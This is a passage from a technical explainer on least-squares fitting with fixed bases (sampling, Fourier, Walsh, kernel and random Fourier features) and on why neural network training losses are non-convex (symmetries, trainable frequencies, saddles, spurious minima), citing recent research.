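Data often come at irregular or random inputs. Suppose someone draws n inputs independently from the measure, and the p features are orthogonal under that measure with mean square 1. Let G be the Gram matrix divided by n. Averaged over all possible draws, G is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a single draw, Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of any curvature of G falling outside the range from 1 − δ to 1 + δ is at most

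2p·exp(−b·n/K), where b = (1 + δ)·ln(1 + δ) − δ.

K is the largest value, over all inputs, of φ1(x)² + ... + φp(x)². It measures how large a combination of the features can be at one input relative to its average size. If a combination is large only in a tiny region, a random sample may contain no points there. The loss is then almost flat in the direction of that combination's coefficients, and the fit can contain a very large multiple of it.

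K is never smaller than p, and Fourier features achieve this minimum because cos²(kx) + sin²(kx) = 1 everywhere. For Legendre polynomials K is p², because they peak at the ends of the interval. The degree-20 polynomial, scaled to have mean square 1, equals 6.4 at x = 1. If the inputs instead follow the Chebyshev measure, which puts more of them near the ends, the orthogonal polynomials are the Chebyshev polynomials and K is only 2p − 1.

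The table applies the bound to 21 features. For random points, it lists how many are enough to keep the condition number at or below 3 with at least 99% probability.

| Features | Points | K | Number sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sines and cosines | equally spaced | 21 | 21 |
| Sines and cosines | uniform random | 21 | 1,620 |
| Polynomials | Chebyshev random | 41 | 3,160 |
| Polynomials | uniform random | 441 | 34,000 |

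The bound is cautious, so fewer random points may be enough in practice, but polynomial fits do need more points with uniform sampling than with Chebyshev sampling. Xu and Zhang (2024) show in *Stability of Least Squares Approximation under Random Sampling* that with uniform random inputs the number of points must grow like the square of the number of polynomial features, up to a logarithmic factor. Cohen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fitted polynomials to noise-free samples of 1/(1 + 25x²) and |x|. The degree with the smallest error grew like √n with uniform inputs and almost in proportion to n with Chebyshev inputs. In every case the fit became very inaccurate as the number of features approached the number of points, even though each fit was a global minimum of its loss and there was no noise to overfit.

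Choosing where to measure can reduce the number of points needed. Adcock's survey describes Christoffel sampling, which draws each input with probability proportional to the sum of its squared features and divides the squared error there by the same sum. Inputs with large features are therefore drawn more often, but each draw gets less weight. The weights are positive, so the fit is still convex. About p·log p points are enough for any fixed basis, including polynomials on an unbounded interval, for which K is infinite under ordinary sampling.

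The logarithm comes from drawing points independently, which leaves some regions empty by chance while others get several points. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) compares two guarantees for noise-free measurements. With 10p·ln(4p) Christoffel points, redrawn until the smallest curvature is at least 1/2, the expected squared error is at most 5 times that of the best combination of the features. An algorithm by Dolbeault and Chkifa achieves the same bound with 4(p − 1) points by choosing each new point based on the earlier ones. For 21 features, the algorithm needs 80 points instead of about 930.

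Christoffel sampling normally requires an orthogonal basis, but on an irregularly shaped domain there may be no known formula for one. Adcock describes a workaround that scatters many candidate points and orthogonalises the features on them numerically, which takes computing time but no extra measurements. *Refinement-based Christoffel sampling for least squares approximation in non-orthogonal bases* (2025) starts from the non-orthogonal features and improves the sampling density step by step, again reaching near-optimal error with about p·log p points.

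### Smooth functions need few terms

By Parseval's identity, the accuracy of a truncated Fourier series depends on how fast the coefficients shrink, which depends on how smooth the function is. Differentiating sin kx gives k·cos kx, so differentiating a function multiplies the size of its coefficients at frequency k by k. If the derivative's coefficients stay bounded, the function's coefficients must shrink at least as fast as 1/k, and if the second derivative's coefficients stay bounded, they must shrink at least as fast as 1/k², and so on.

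Take the function |x| on the interval from −π to π, repeated periodically. It is continuous but has corners. Zhumekenov, Uteuliyeva and colleagues (2019), in *Fourier Neural Networks*, give its series as

|x| = π/2 − (4/π)·(cos x + cos 3x/9 + cos 5x/25 + ...),

and use Parseval's identity to show that the squared error after n terms is at most a constant divided by n³. The derivative of |x| is a square wave, which is −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Differentiating the series term by term gives

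(4/π)·(sin x + sin 3x/3 + sin 5x/5 + ...).

The square wave's coefficients shrink only like 1/k because it has jumps, so its squared error falls like 1/n. Doubling the number of terms divides the squared error by about eight for |x| but only by about two for the square wave. If a periodic function has a Taylor series that converges to it around every point, its Fourier coefficients shrink exponentially.

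Near a jump, the truncated series also oscillates, an effect called ringing or the Gibbs phenomenon. The first peak of the n-term sum lies at x = π/(2n). Its height is 1.27 with one term and 1.20 with two, and it approaches 1.18 as n grows. The square wave's height is 1, so the overshoot never falls below about 9% of the jump from −1 to 1. Extra terms make the peak narrower and move it closer to the jump. The squared error therefore still tends to zero, consistent with Parseval's identity, but the largest error does not. Each sum is the best fit with its features under squared error, so shrinking the high-frequency coefficients to reduce the ringing increases the squared error and blurs the jump.

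Ringing can also appear when the function itself has no jump. A Fourier series is periodic, so a straight line from −π to π becomes a sawtooth that jumps wherever one copy meets the next. Chebyshev polynomials avoid this. The degree-k polynomial is cos(k·arccos x), up to scaling, so a Chebyshev expansion is a cosine series in the angle arccos x. As this angle goes round the circle, x moves from 1 to −1 and back, so the two ends of the interval never meet.

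### Parity functions, the Fourier basis for bit strings

Fourier expansions also exist for functions of bits. For any subset of the positions in a string of d bits, the parity function is 1 if the number of ones in those positions is even and −1 if it is odd. There are 2^d such functions, one for each subset, and engineers call them Walsh functions. The parity function of a single bit is 1 when the bit is 0 and −1 when the bit is 1, just like cos x at 0 and π. The parity function of several bits is the product of their single-bit parity functions.

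The product of two different parity functions is another parity function, which is 1 on half of the 2^d strings and −1 on the other half, so it averages to zero. The functions are therefore orthogonal on the full set of strings, and each coefficient is the average of f(x) times its parity function.

For example, let f be 1 if both bits of a two-bit string are 1, and 0 otherwise. Write χ1 and χ2 for the parities of the individual bits and χ12 for the parity of both. The four averages give

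f = (1 − χ1 − χ2 + χ12)/4.

The squared coefficients sum to 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, which equals the average of f², as Parseval's identity requires. Parities of many bits are the counterpart of high-frequency waves, because flipping any chosen bit changes the parity's sign. If the target is a parity and the model contains only other parities, the best fit over all strings is zero everywhere.

Real data sets contain only some of the possible strings, so parity functions are usually not orthogonal on them. Drake and Ventura, in *An Empirical Comparison of Spectral Learning Methods for Classification*, measured how much this matters on nine two-class problems. They selected parity, AND or OR functions as features and set the coefficients either with a separate average for each feature or with one joint least-squares fit. When they preferred features that involve few bits, the two methods differed significantly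 in 19 of the 27 combinations of problem and feature type, and the joint fit was more accurate in 15 of those. On a chess problem with parity features, the joint fit was 94.9% accurate, compared with 87.0% for separate averages. The joint fit was less accurate on one of the medical data sets, perhaps because its greater flexibility led to overfitting.

Drake and Ventura also tried choosing the features most correlated with the labels, which would be the right choice if the features were orthogonal. On the chess problem, the first ten parity functions chosen this way had an average correlation of 0.992 with one another, so they were nearly identical. Even with jointly fitted coefficients, accuracy was only 83.2%.

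### Kernels

A fit can also use infinitely many fixed features. To see how, start with the ridge fit. Its solution (ΦᵀΦ + nλI)c = Φᵀy can also be written as

c = Φᵀa, where (ΦΦᵀ + nλI)a = y.

Substituting c = Φᵀa into the first equation confirms that the two forms agree. The table ΦΦᵀ has one row and one column for each data point, and its entries are inner products between the feature lists of two data points. Write this inner product as k(x, x′) = φ1(x)φ1(x′) + ... + φp(x)φp(x′), which is called the kernel. The fitted function is then

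f(x) = a1·k(x1, x) + ... + an·k(xn, x).

Fitting and prediction use only the kernel, not the individual features, so the feature list can be infinite as long as the kernel has a simple formula. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2s²)), where s is a width chosen in advance. The fitted curve is then a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on the data points. Finding it is still a convex problem, with n unknowns however many features there are.

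According to Saiapin and Batselier, the computation required by exact kernel methods grows as n³ or faster with the number of data points n, which makes these methods impractical for tens of millions of points on modest computers.

### Random Fourier features

In 2007 Rahimi and Recht proposed replacing the infinite feature list with a finite random one. Wu, Barreau and colleagues (2026) summarise the method in *Alternating Levenberg-Marquardt Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Fourier-Enhanced Features*. It rests on Bochner's theorem, which concerns continuous kernels that depend only on the difference x − x′. The theorem states that such a function is a valid kernel exactly when it is a mixture of waves with non-negative weights. If the kernel equals 1 at x = x′, the weights sum to 1 and form a probability distribution over frequencies ω. The kernel is then an average over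 that distribution:

k(x, x′) = average of cos(ω·(x − x′)).

For a Gaussian kernel of width s, the frequencies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/s, so a narrower kernel needs higher frequencies.

1. Choose the kernel and its width, which fixes the distribution of frequencies.
2. Draw D frequencies ω1, ..., ωD at random from that distribution, and do not change them afterwards.
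3. For each frequency, use the two features cos(ωj·x)/√D and sin(ωj·x)/√D.
4. Fit the 2D coefficients by least squares with a ridge penalty.

Because cos(u − v) = cos u·cos v + sin u·sin v, the inner product of the feature lists for x and x′ is the average of cos(ωj·(x − x′)) over the D drawn frequencies, which approaches the kernel as D grows. For two inputs one unit apart and a Gaussian kernel with s = 1, the exact value is 0.607. The typical error is 0.045 with 100 frequencies and 0.0045 with 10,000, so each extra correct digit requires a hundred times as many frequencies.

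In return, the amount of computation no longer grows with the cube of the number of data points. With a million points and 1,000 frequencies, building the Gram matrix takes about 4 × 10¹² multiplications, while an exact kernel fit takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations.

Random Fourier features are generally not orthogonal on the data. Two of the drawn frequencies may be close together, which makes their columns nearly dependent. The ridge penalty limits the resulting instability in the coefficients. The fit is still convex because the frequencies are fixed.

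## Why does convexity fail when the features are trained too?

If the fit adjusts the frequencies of random Fourier features as well as the coefficients, the output is no longer affine in all the fitted parameters, so the convexity proof for a fixed basis does not apply. The loss could still be convex, because the proof's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Vidal, Bruna and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematics of Deep Learning*, explain that a neural network's loss is usually non-convex because the network multiplies weights from different layers and applies nonlinear activation functions. The hidden units are also interchangeable, which leads to a short proof that the loss is non-convex for almost every two-layer network.

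### Products of weights

The stacked-layer example from earlier is a network with one hidden unit, no activation function and the output a·w·x. For a data point with x = 1 and y = 1, its loss (aw − 1)² is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at the origin, halfway between them. The Hessian shows where the trouble comes from:

| | a | w |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2w² | 4aw − 2 |
| **w** | 4aw − 2 | 2a² |

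The diagonal entries are never negative, so the loss is convex in each weight alone. The off-diagonal entries appear because a and w multiply each other. At the origin, the diagonal entries are zero and the off-diagonal entries are −2, so the curvature is −2 when a and w increase together and +2 when one increases as the other decreases.

The loss also curves downwards right next to its best points. The determinant of the Hessian is 4(1 − aw)(3aw − 1), which is negative wherever aw is above 1 or below 1/3. At a = w = 1.1, just past a perfect fit, the two curvatures are 5.26 and −0.42. The settings with zero loss form the curve aw = 1, and a straight line between two points on one branch leaves the curve. For example, (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss, but their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) has a loss of 0.32.

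With a fixed basis, the loss with a ridge penalty always has exactly one minimiser. Here, adding 0.5(a² + w²) to the loss gives two minimisers, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71), both with output 0.5. If the penalty's coefficient is 1 or more, the two merge at the origin, where the model outputs zero for every input. Even then, the penalised loss is not convex farther from the origin.

This example has no spurious local minimum. The gradient is zero only at the origin and on the curve of perfect fits, and gradient descent with small steps ends at the origin only if it starts on the line a = −w. Vidal and colleagues cite a similar earlier result that, for all networks with one hidden layer and no activation function, every critical point is either a global minimum or a saddle point.

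### Interchangeable hidden units

The function |x| is the sum of two ReLUs, max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The hidden weights are 1 and −1, and swapping the two units gives −1 and 1 without changing the function. If the loss were convex, the average of these two settings would fit |x| at least as well. But the average sets both hidden weights to zero, so the network outputs zero everywhere and fits worse, which means the loss is not convex.

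The same idea gives a general proof. If the loss of a two-layer network with m hidden units were convex, averaging any setting of the weights over all m! orderings of the units could not raise the loss, because every ordering has the same loss. After averaging, every unit has the mean of the original units' weights, so the units are identical and the network computes a single feature times a coefficient. Convexity would therefore mean that m hidden units never fit the data better than one. So if some m-unit network fits better than every one-unit network, the loss is not convex.

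The number of equivalent settings grows quickly with the number of units. Ten different units have 3,628,800 orderings. If the activation function is tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 with tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), flipping the signs of a unit's hidden and output weights also leaves the function unchanged. This raises the total to about 3.7 billion. According to *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017), problems with this symmetry generally have an exponential number of optima separated by saddle points.

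Symmetry breaks convexity only when averaging equivalent solutions makes the fit worse. When we included the feature x twice in a line through the origin, swapping the two coefficients also changed nothing, but the average of two best fits was another best fit. Zhang, Qu and Wright (2020), in *From Symmetry to Geometry*, give another example, the squared length of a vector, which is convex and doesn't change when the vector is rotated. They argue that in practical statistics and signal processing problems, symmetry usually does cause non-convexity, but often of a harmless kind. One example is dictionary learning, which looks for basic patterns and the coefficients that combine them into the data. In several such problems, under restrictive assumptions, researchers have proved that every local minimum is a reordered, sign-flipped or rotated copy of the true solution, and that the loss curves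 downwards at the points between copies. Zhang and colleagues warn that other symmetric problems lack this structure.

### Averaging two trained networks

Researchers also try the midpoint test on real networks. They train the same architecture twice from different random starting weights and measure the loss along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. The barrier is the highest loss on this line minus the average loss at its ends. If the loss were convex and equal at both ends, the barrier could not be positive.

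Some of the barrier may exist only because the two networks store similar units in a different order. In 2022 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the barrier disappears if the networks are wide enough and the units of one are reordered to match the other. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the first successful demonstration needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Its own experiments matched pairs of ResNet-20 networks (20-layer image classifiers) on a standard set of small photographs. At the usual width and at twice that width, the barrier stayed large after matching. At 16 times the width, accuracy rose by about 0.2 percentage points a little way along the line and then fell towards the midpoint. Reordering therefore doesn't remove the non-convexity at ordinary widths, although the matching algorithm may have missed a better order.

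Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that very wide networks can pass a version of the test without any reordering. At 32 times the usual width, the midpoint of two ResNet-20 networks was only 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. Its loss was still clearly higher, which they explain by the multiplication of weights across layers. Averaging roughly halves each network's contribution to each layer, so after L layers the output is about (1/2)^L times the sum of the two networks' outputs. The right class usually still has the largest output, but all the outputs are too small, which makes the network underconfident. When they rescaled the outputs by a constant chosen on a fifth of the test data, the barrier on the rest was only 0.087. The barrier is small only after this correction, and a small barrier along one line doesn't make the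 loss convex.

### A trainable frequency

A model with a single adjustable number has no weights to multiply together and no units to swap, but nonlinearity alone can still make its loss non-convex. Suppose the data come from sin(ω₀x) for x between −T and T, and we fit sin(ωx) by changing only ω. The mean squared error is

L(ω) = average of (sin ωx − sin ω₀x)² over the window.

Expand the square and use two identities: sin²ωx = (1 − cos 2ωx)/2, and 2·sin ωx·sin ω₀x = cos((ω − ω₀)x) − cos((ω + ω₀)x). The average of cos kx over the window is sin(kT)/(kT). Writing S(u) for sin(u)/u, with S(0) = 1, we get

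L(ω) = 1 − S((ω − ω₀)T) + S((ω + ω₀)T) − ½S(2ωT) − ½S(2ω₀T).

If both waves go through many cycles in the window, the last three terms are tiny. The loss is then close to 1 − S(u), where u = (ω − ω₀)T is the frequency error times the half-width of the window. S(u) is a wave that shrinks as u moves away from zero, so the loss has a deep valley at u = 0 and shallower valleys on both sides. The slope of 1 − S(u) is zero at u = 0 and wherever else tan u = u. The table lists the first few of these points above ω₀ = 10.

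| u | Type of point | Approximate loss | ω if T = 5 | ω if T = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | global minimum | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4.49 | peak | 1.22 | 10.9 | 10.09 |
| 7.73 | local minimum | 0.87 | 11.5 | 10.15 |
| 10.90 | peak | 1.09 | 12.2 | 10.22 |
| 14.07 | local minimum | 0.93 | 12.8 | 10.28 |

Gradient descent with small steps reaches the target frequency ω₀ only if it starts between the two nearest peaks of the loss, where |ω − ω₀| < 4.49/T. Within this range, the loss is convex only up to about 2.08/T from ω₀.

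More data makes the basin narrower. A search that starts at ω = 10.5 succeeds when T = 5. When T = 50, the same start has u = 25, and the search moves away from the target and stops near 10.53, with a loss of 0.96. Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2022), in *Sinusoidal Frequency Estimation by Gradient Descent*, describe the limit as the signal gets longer. The ripples flatten until the loss is zero at the right frequency and constant everywhere else, so its slope doesn't indicate which way to move. Takhanov (2025), in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, proves a related result for general models. If the target's frequencies are drawn at random from a wide enough range, the gradient hardly depends on which target was drawn.

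*Quantum Sinusoidal Neural Networks* (2024) fits sin(w1·x) + sin(w2·x) to four data points and plots the loss over the two trainable frequencies, w1 and w2. The plot shows one global minimum, at (1, 1), surrounded by eight shallower valleys. Most of 20 runs from different starting weights got stuck in a local minimum.

### Fixing the frequency and fitting the amplitude

Now hold ω fixed and let the fit choose only the amplitude c in c·sin(ωx). With the same approximation as before, the loss is

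½c² − c·S(u) + ½,

a parabola in c with its minimum at c = S(u). Every start reaches it. But if the fixed frequency is 11.5 and T = 5, the best amplitude is only about 0.13 and the loss is 0.49, hardly better than the 0.5 from predicting zero everywhere.

Using many fixed frequencies solves this. Suppose we space the frequencies π/T apart, so that the sines are orthogonal on the window, and the target's frequency is halfway between two of them. The two nearest sines then capture about 81% of the target's mean square and the nearest four about 90%, but reaching 99% takes about 40. One trained frequency could replace all of these sines if the search found the right value.

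Fitting the amplitude exactly at every step does not make the search for the frequency easier. Substituting the best amplitude, c = S(u), into the loss gives ½(1 − S(u)²). The nearest peaks of this loss are at u = ±π, where the two waves are orthogonal and the best amplitude is zero, so the basin now extends π/T on each side of the target frequency instead of 4.49/T. Between u = π and u = 4.49, the overlap S(u) is negative, so the best fit is an upside-down wave. This fit improves as the frequency moves further from the target, until the loss reaches a local minimum at u = 4.49.

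In *How Far Can a Trainable Frequency Move?*, Poppel, Baumann and colleagues (2026) prove both limits for gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps on a single complex wave. They also test the limits on simulated one-qubit circuits that compute a constant plus one wave, whose frequency, amplitude and phase can all be trained. They trained the circuits with Adam, a common version of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes and keeps some momentum. Runs that missed the target stopped where the theory puts the local minima. For example, their median distance from the target, in units of π/T, was 2.42 on one window and 2.46 on another, and the predicted distance is 2.459. Of 768 runs that started 1.5 or 1.7 units away, only 11 reached the target.

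The starting amplitude matters too. When the frequency started half a step from its target and trained together with the amplitude from the start, only 73% of runs reached the target, because about half of them began with the wave upside down. When the amplitude and phase first trained alone for 2,000 training steps, 99% reached it. A classical model with 13 trainable frequencies depended on its starting frequencies in the same way, so this dependence is not specific to quantum circuits.

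Signal-processing engineers usually avoid the problem by searching a coarse grid of fixed frequencies and then refining the best one. Hayes and colleagues instead let each wave fade over time at a trainable rate. A fading wave overlaps mainly with the beginning of the signal, so the fading acts like a shorter window and widens the basin. Gradient descent can fade the wave, shift its frequency, and then restore it. On mixtures of 2, 8 and 32 waves, this worked better than training ordinary waves, whose error barely fell. The loss is still non-convex, and results became slightly worse with more waves, possibly because several model waves sometimes converged to the same target wave.

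### Flat sheets and curved surfaces

With a fixed basis, the model's possible outputs at the data points form a flat sheet, as we saw for least squares. Rowan describes trained features as tracing out a curved surface instead. For example, the sine waves sin(ωx) form a curve, but the average of sin 9x and sin 11x is cos x·sin 10x, which is not on that curve.

When the gradient is zero, the error is perpendicular to every direction in which a small parameter change can move the output. On a flat sheet, these directions are the same everywhere and span the whole sheet, so by Pythagoras's theorem no other point on the sheet has a smaller error. On a curved surface, they describe only the surface near the current point, and a much better fit may lie elsewhere.

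The sine wave has only one direction, x·cos(ωx), the derivative of the output with respect to ω. At the local minimum near ω = 11.5, the gradient is zero, so the error has zero inner product with this function. The loss there is still about 0.9, almost twice the loss from predicting zero.

### How a network can get stuck at zero

A neural network with output a1·h1(x) + ... + am·hm(x), where each feature h depends on hidden weights, has a bad stationary point when every coefficient is zero and every feature is orthogonal to the target. The network then outputs zero everywhere. Changing a hidden weight has no effect on the output, because its feature is multiplied by zero, so the gradient with respect to the hidden weights is zero. The gradient with respect to each coefficient is proportional to the inner product of its feature with the target, which is also zero. The simplest case is the origin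 in (aw − 1)².

With a fixed basis, the same features and coefficients would also give zero gradient, but zero would be the best fit because no combination of these features overlaps with the target. With trained features, the network may be able to fit the target perfectly after its hidden weights change. The point is a saddle if some small change in the hidden weights would make a feature overlap with the target.

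Rowan found that Newton's method often ends at such a point. The network had two hidden layers of 10 tanh units each, with 140 parameters, and was trained to fit 2·sin(4πx) at 100 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1. Rowan used the exact Hessian with two common safeguards. Each update moved only 5% of the full Newton step, and the method added 0.05 to the curvature in every direction to prevent very large steps where the loss was almost flat.

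In 9 of 10 runs, training ended at the zero function. In the run that Rowan shows in detail, nine of the last layer's ten features had become constant and the tenth resembled sin(πx) plus a constant. All ten are orthogonal to the target. Adam fitted the target accurately with the same architecture, so the network could represent it.

At the end of training, most of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the loss's curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, were close to zero. The rest were about evenly split between positive and negative. The structure of the stationary point explains this pattern, because when all the coefficients are exactly zero, changing the 130 hidden weights leaves the loss unchanged. At most 10 eigenvalues can therefore be positive and at most 10 negative.

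Newton's method can end at a saddle because it moves towards a point where the gradient is zero, even if that means going uphill. For example, with the loss (aw − 1)², a full Newton step from a = w = 0.3 leads to a = w = −0.07 and raises the loss from 0.83 to 0.99. The next step lands almost exactly on the saddle at the origin. Gradient descent from the same start increases both weights towards 1 and reaches a perfect fit. Rowan's safeguard of adding 0.05 to every curvature cannot prevent this failure where the curvature is below −0.05.

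Rowan also tried features that oscillate more, with slightly different settings for the optimiser:

| Network | Runs that ended at the zero function |
|---|---|
| tanh units | 9 of 10 |
| sine units in place of tanh | 4 of 5 |
| tanh units with the input passed through 20 random Fourier features | about half |

The learned features in the last two networks were varied and had higher frequencies, but they were still orthogonal to the target. With Fourier features, most of the other runs did not converge. When Rowan trained a sine network to solve a simple differential equation, all 5 runs ended at zero.

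These experiments are evidence more about Newton's method than about how common bad solutions are. The method can solve least squares over a fixed basis in one step, but can become almost useless when the features are trained. However, the networks were tiny, and each setting had about ten runs or fewer. Nine failures in ten runs are statistically compatible with a true failure rate between about 56% and nearly 100%. The target may also have made failure unusually likely. It averages to zero over the interval, so a constant feature is orthogonal to it, and a tanh unit becomes almost constant whenever its input is large. Rowan did not test targets with a nonzero average.

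The results also don't show that networks have many spurious local minima, since the points Rowan examined were saddles. Methods that use curvature without going uphill can avoid saddles. BFGS builds an approximate Hessian from past gradients and keeps all its curvatures positive. Saddle-free Newton methods change the exact Hessian so that the search moves away from saddles. In Rowan's doughnut example, where exact Newton had not favored minima, both methods reached one of the two minima from all 15 starting points.

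### Keeping a learned basis orthonormal

Orthogonal features make a fixed basis easy to fit, but requiring trained features to stay orthonormal (orthogonal and of length 1) does not make the search for the basis convex, because the allowed bases do not form a convex set.

In the plane, (1, 0) and (0, 1) form an orthonormal basis. Turning it by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The average of the two bases is (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which are orthogonal but have length 0.71. In any number of dimensions, even with infinitely many functions, the average of two different orthonormal bases is not orthonormal. The bases differ in at least one feature, and the average of the two versions of that feature has length less than 1, because the midpoint between two different points on a sphere lies inside it.

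Kamkari, Nabizadeh and Solomon (2026), in *Learning Orthonormal Bases for Function Spaces*, developed a way to move through this curved set without leaving it. They start from the Fourier basis and rotate it gradually, with a neural network setting the rotation at each moment. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so the basis stays orthonormal. They also proved that rotating in only one plane at a time can bring the basis arbitrarily close to any other in a very large class. In one test, they trained a basis on functions with a jump in the middle, which cause ringing in a Fourier series. With about 100 basis functions, the reconstruction error was an order of magnitude lower than with the alternatives they tried.

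The instructions for rotating the basis form a flat space, since adding or averaging two of them gives another valid instruction. This removes the constraint but doesn't make the loss convex. Suppose the data in a plane have variance 3 horizontally and 1 vertically, and we want a basis turned by an angle θ whose first vector captures as much variance as possible. We can score each basis with a small version of the objective that Kamkari and colleagues use, weighting the variances along the two basis vectors by 2/3 and 1/3. The score is then 2 + (1/3)cos 2θ. It is highest at 0 and 180 degrees, where the basis vectors differ only in sign, and lowest at 90 degrees, halfway between them.

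In this case the non-convexity does little harm. The best basis consists of the data's principal components, and standard eigenvalue algorithms find those reliably in any finite number of dimensions. Training a network to rotate an infinite basis has no such guarantee. Kamkari and colleagues report that it can require long sequences of rotations, which make optimisation harder and training slower.

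## How hard can training become without convexity?

Some non-convex training problems are still easy, either because they have no spurious local minima or because a different method finds the global minimum directly. For some networks with just two or three units, though, no known algorithm finds the best weights in a reasonable time on every data set.

### Linear networks

The model a·w·x, with its loss (aw − 1)², is a small linear network, which has several layers of weights but no activation function. Its loss is not convex but has no spurious local minimum. In 1989 Baldi and Hornik proved that no linear network with one hidden layer has spurious local minima, given squared error and mild conditions on the data. Kawaguchi extended the result to any number of layers in 2016. Christof (2020), in *On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems*, notes that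 such networks behave like convex problems in this respect.

The proof is short when each layer has a single weight. For a data point with x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is (w1·w2·…·wL − 1)². Its slope with respect to one weight is 2(w1·w2·…·wL − 1) times the product of the other weights. All the slopes are zero only if the fit is perfect or at least two weights are zero. In the second case the loss is 1, and we can lower it by replacing the zeros with small numbers whose signs make the whole product positive, so only perfect fits are local minima.

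With several inputs and outputs, a narrow hidden layer limits what the network can compute. Suppose the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have targets (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the network has one hidden unit. The unit can carry the first input to the first output, with a loss of 1, or the second input to the second output, with a loss of 9. The same two losses appeared when we chose the best single feature out of two, and there the worse choice was a local minimum. Here it is a saddle, because the network can turn gradually from one direction to the other. When it has turned by an angle t, the loss with the best scaling is

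10 − (1 + 2·sin²t)²,

which falls steadily from 9 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 90 degrees.

Training a fully connected linear network doesn't require gradient descent. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026) point out in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* that it is the same as reduced-rank regression, a standard statistical problem with an explicit solution. The narrowest layer sets the rank, and the other layers make no difference to the best fit.

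Gradient descent can nevertheless be very slow on a linear network. With three or more layers of one weight each, every second derivative is zero at the origin, so the loss is almost flat nearby. If all the weights start at 0.01 and the step size is 0.1, bringing them to 0.9 takes about 30 steps with two layers, 500 with three and 1.7 million with five. With five layers, starting the weights at 0.5 instead reduces the number to fewer than 20 steps.

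### One sigmoid unit

A single sigmoid unit trained with squared error can have a spurious local minimum, as we saw with two data points and one coefficient. With more inputs, the number of minima can grow exponentially, as Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved in 1996. Suppose there are 20 inputs, and each has its own copy of those two data points, with all the other inputs set to zero. The loss is then a sum of 20 separate losses, one for each weight, and each has one global minimum and one spurious one. Every combination of these is a local minimum of the total loss, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, local minima, and only one is global.

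This example is still easy to solve, because one can search for each weight separately. So the number of local minima does not by itself measure how hard a problem is. But the example shows that gradient descent from a random start can be almost certain to miss the global minimum.

### ReLU networks that fit a straight line

A ReLU unit is linear wherever its input is positive, which creates a trap for networks of any width. Take the three Edinburgh data points, and choose the weights so that every unit is active at all three inputs and the output is the best straight line, with its loss of 0.077. Small changes to the weights leave every unit active, so the output at the data points still follows a straight line and the loss cannot fall. Yet two units can fit the data exactly:

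f(x) = σ(1.09x + 0.23) − 0.59·σ(x − 1.9).

The straight line is therefore a spurious local minimum. Christof reports that Yun and colleagues proved that two-layer networks with ReLU-like units have such minima for almost all data sets. Christof and Kowalczyk later extended the construction to deep networks and to every target that isn't a straight line or flat plane.

These proofs show that the minima exist but not that training ends at one. Safran and Shamir tested whether it does in 2018, using data that should have been favourable. They drew the inputs from a normal distribution and computed the targets with a small ReLU network whose hidden weights were orthonormal, so a network of the same size could fit the targets perfectly. They proved with computer assistance that spurious local minima exist when both networks have between 6 and 20 units. In their experiments, gradient descent often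 ended at one, and did so more often as the networks grew. Giving the trained network slightly more units than the target network made this much less common.

### Why extra units help

Suppose the data are y = 1 at x = 1 and y = 2 at x = −1, and the model is a sum of ReLUs,

f(x) = σ(w1·x) + ... + σ(wm·x).

A unit with a positive weight responds only to the first data point, and a unit with a negative weight only to the second. With small starting weights and small steps, gradient descent never changes a weight's sign, so it reaches zero loss if both signs are present at the start. The loss ends at 4 if all the weights start positive and at 1 if they all start negative. With random signs, the chance that they all match is 1/2 for two units and 1/512 for ten. Bad minima exist at every width, but a random start becomes less likely to lead to one as the width grows.

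A network with at least as many hidden units as data points can fit any training set exactly, as long as equal inputs have equal outputs. One way is to project the inputs onto a random direction, sort them, and give each data point a ReLU that becomes positive just before it. Each unit is zero at all the earlier points, so we can solve for the coefficients in order. This is an ordinary fixed-basis fit, and it can overfit like any other.

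Theorems about gradient descent on wide networks also need assumptions. Many require far more units than data points, and some rely on lazy training, in which the hidden weights barely move. Christof reviewed the positive results and found that they typically hold only under restrictive assumptions about the architecture, the amount of extra width or the data.

### The price of flexibility

Christof also gives a general argument that connects bad stationary points to what makes networks useful. Suppose a network has 30 parameters and is fitted to 100 data points. At any setting of the weights where the outputs are differentiable, small changes to the weights can move the list of 100 outputs in at most 30 independent directions. If we choose labels by adding to the current outputs a list of errors perpendicular to all of those directions, the gradient of the squared error is zero at that setting.

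With a fixed basis, this setting would be the best fit. But even a small network can usually fit any nonzero list of labels better than the zero function can. Christof proves this for many standard activation functions with as few as two to four units per layer. Some other setting of the weights can therefore fit part of the invented errors. If the errors are large enough, that setting has a lower total loss than the original, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. The original setting is therefore a saddle or a spurious local minimum.

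Fixed features avoid this problem only by being less flexible. If there are fewer features than data points, some sets of labels are orthogonal to every feature, and no choice of coefficients fits them better than setting every coefficient to zero. Christof's theorem rules out a general guarantee that every local minimum is global whatever the labels. It doesn't imply that ordinary data sets have many bad minima, since the constructed labels depend on the chosen weights and may look nothing like real data. Penalizing large weights does not eliminate bad minima in general. For smooth activation functions and enough data points, Christof proves that some combinations of labels and penalty strength still give arbitrarily bad spurious minima.

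### NP-hard training problems

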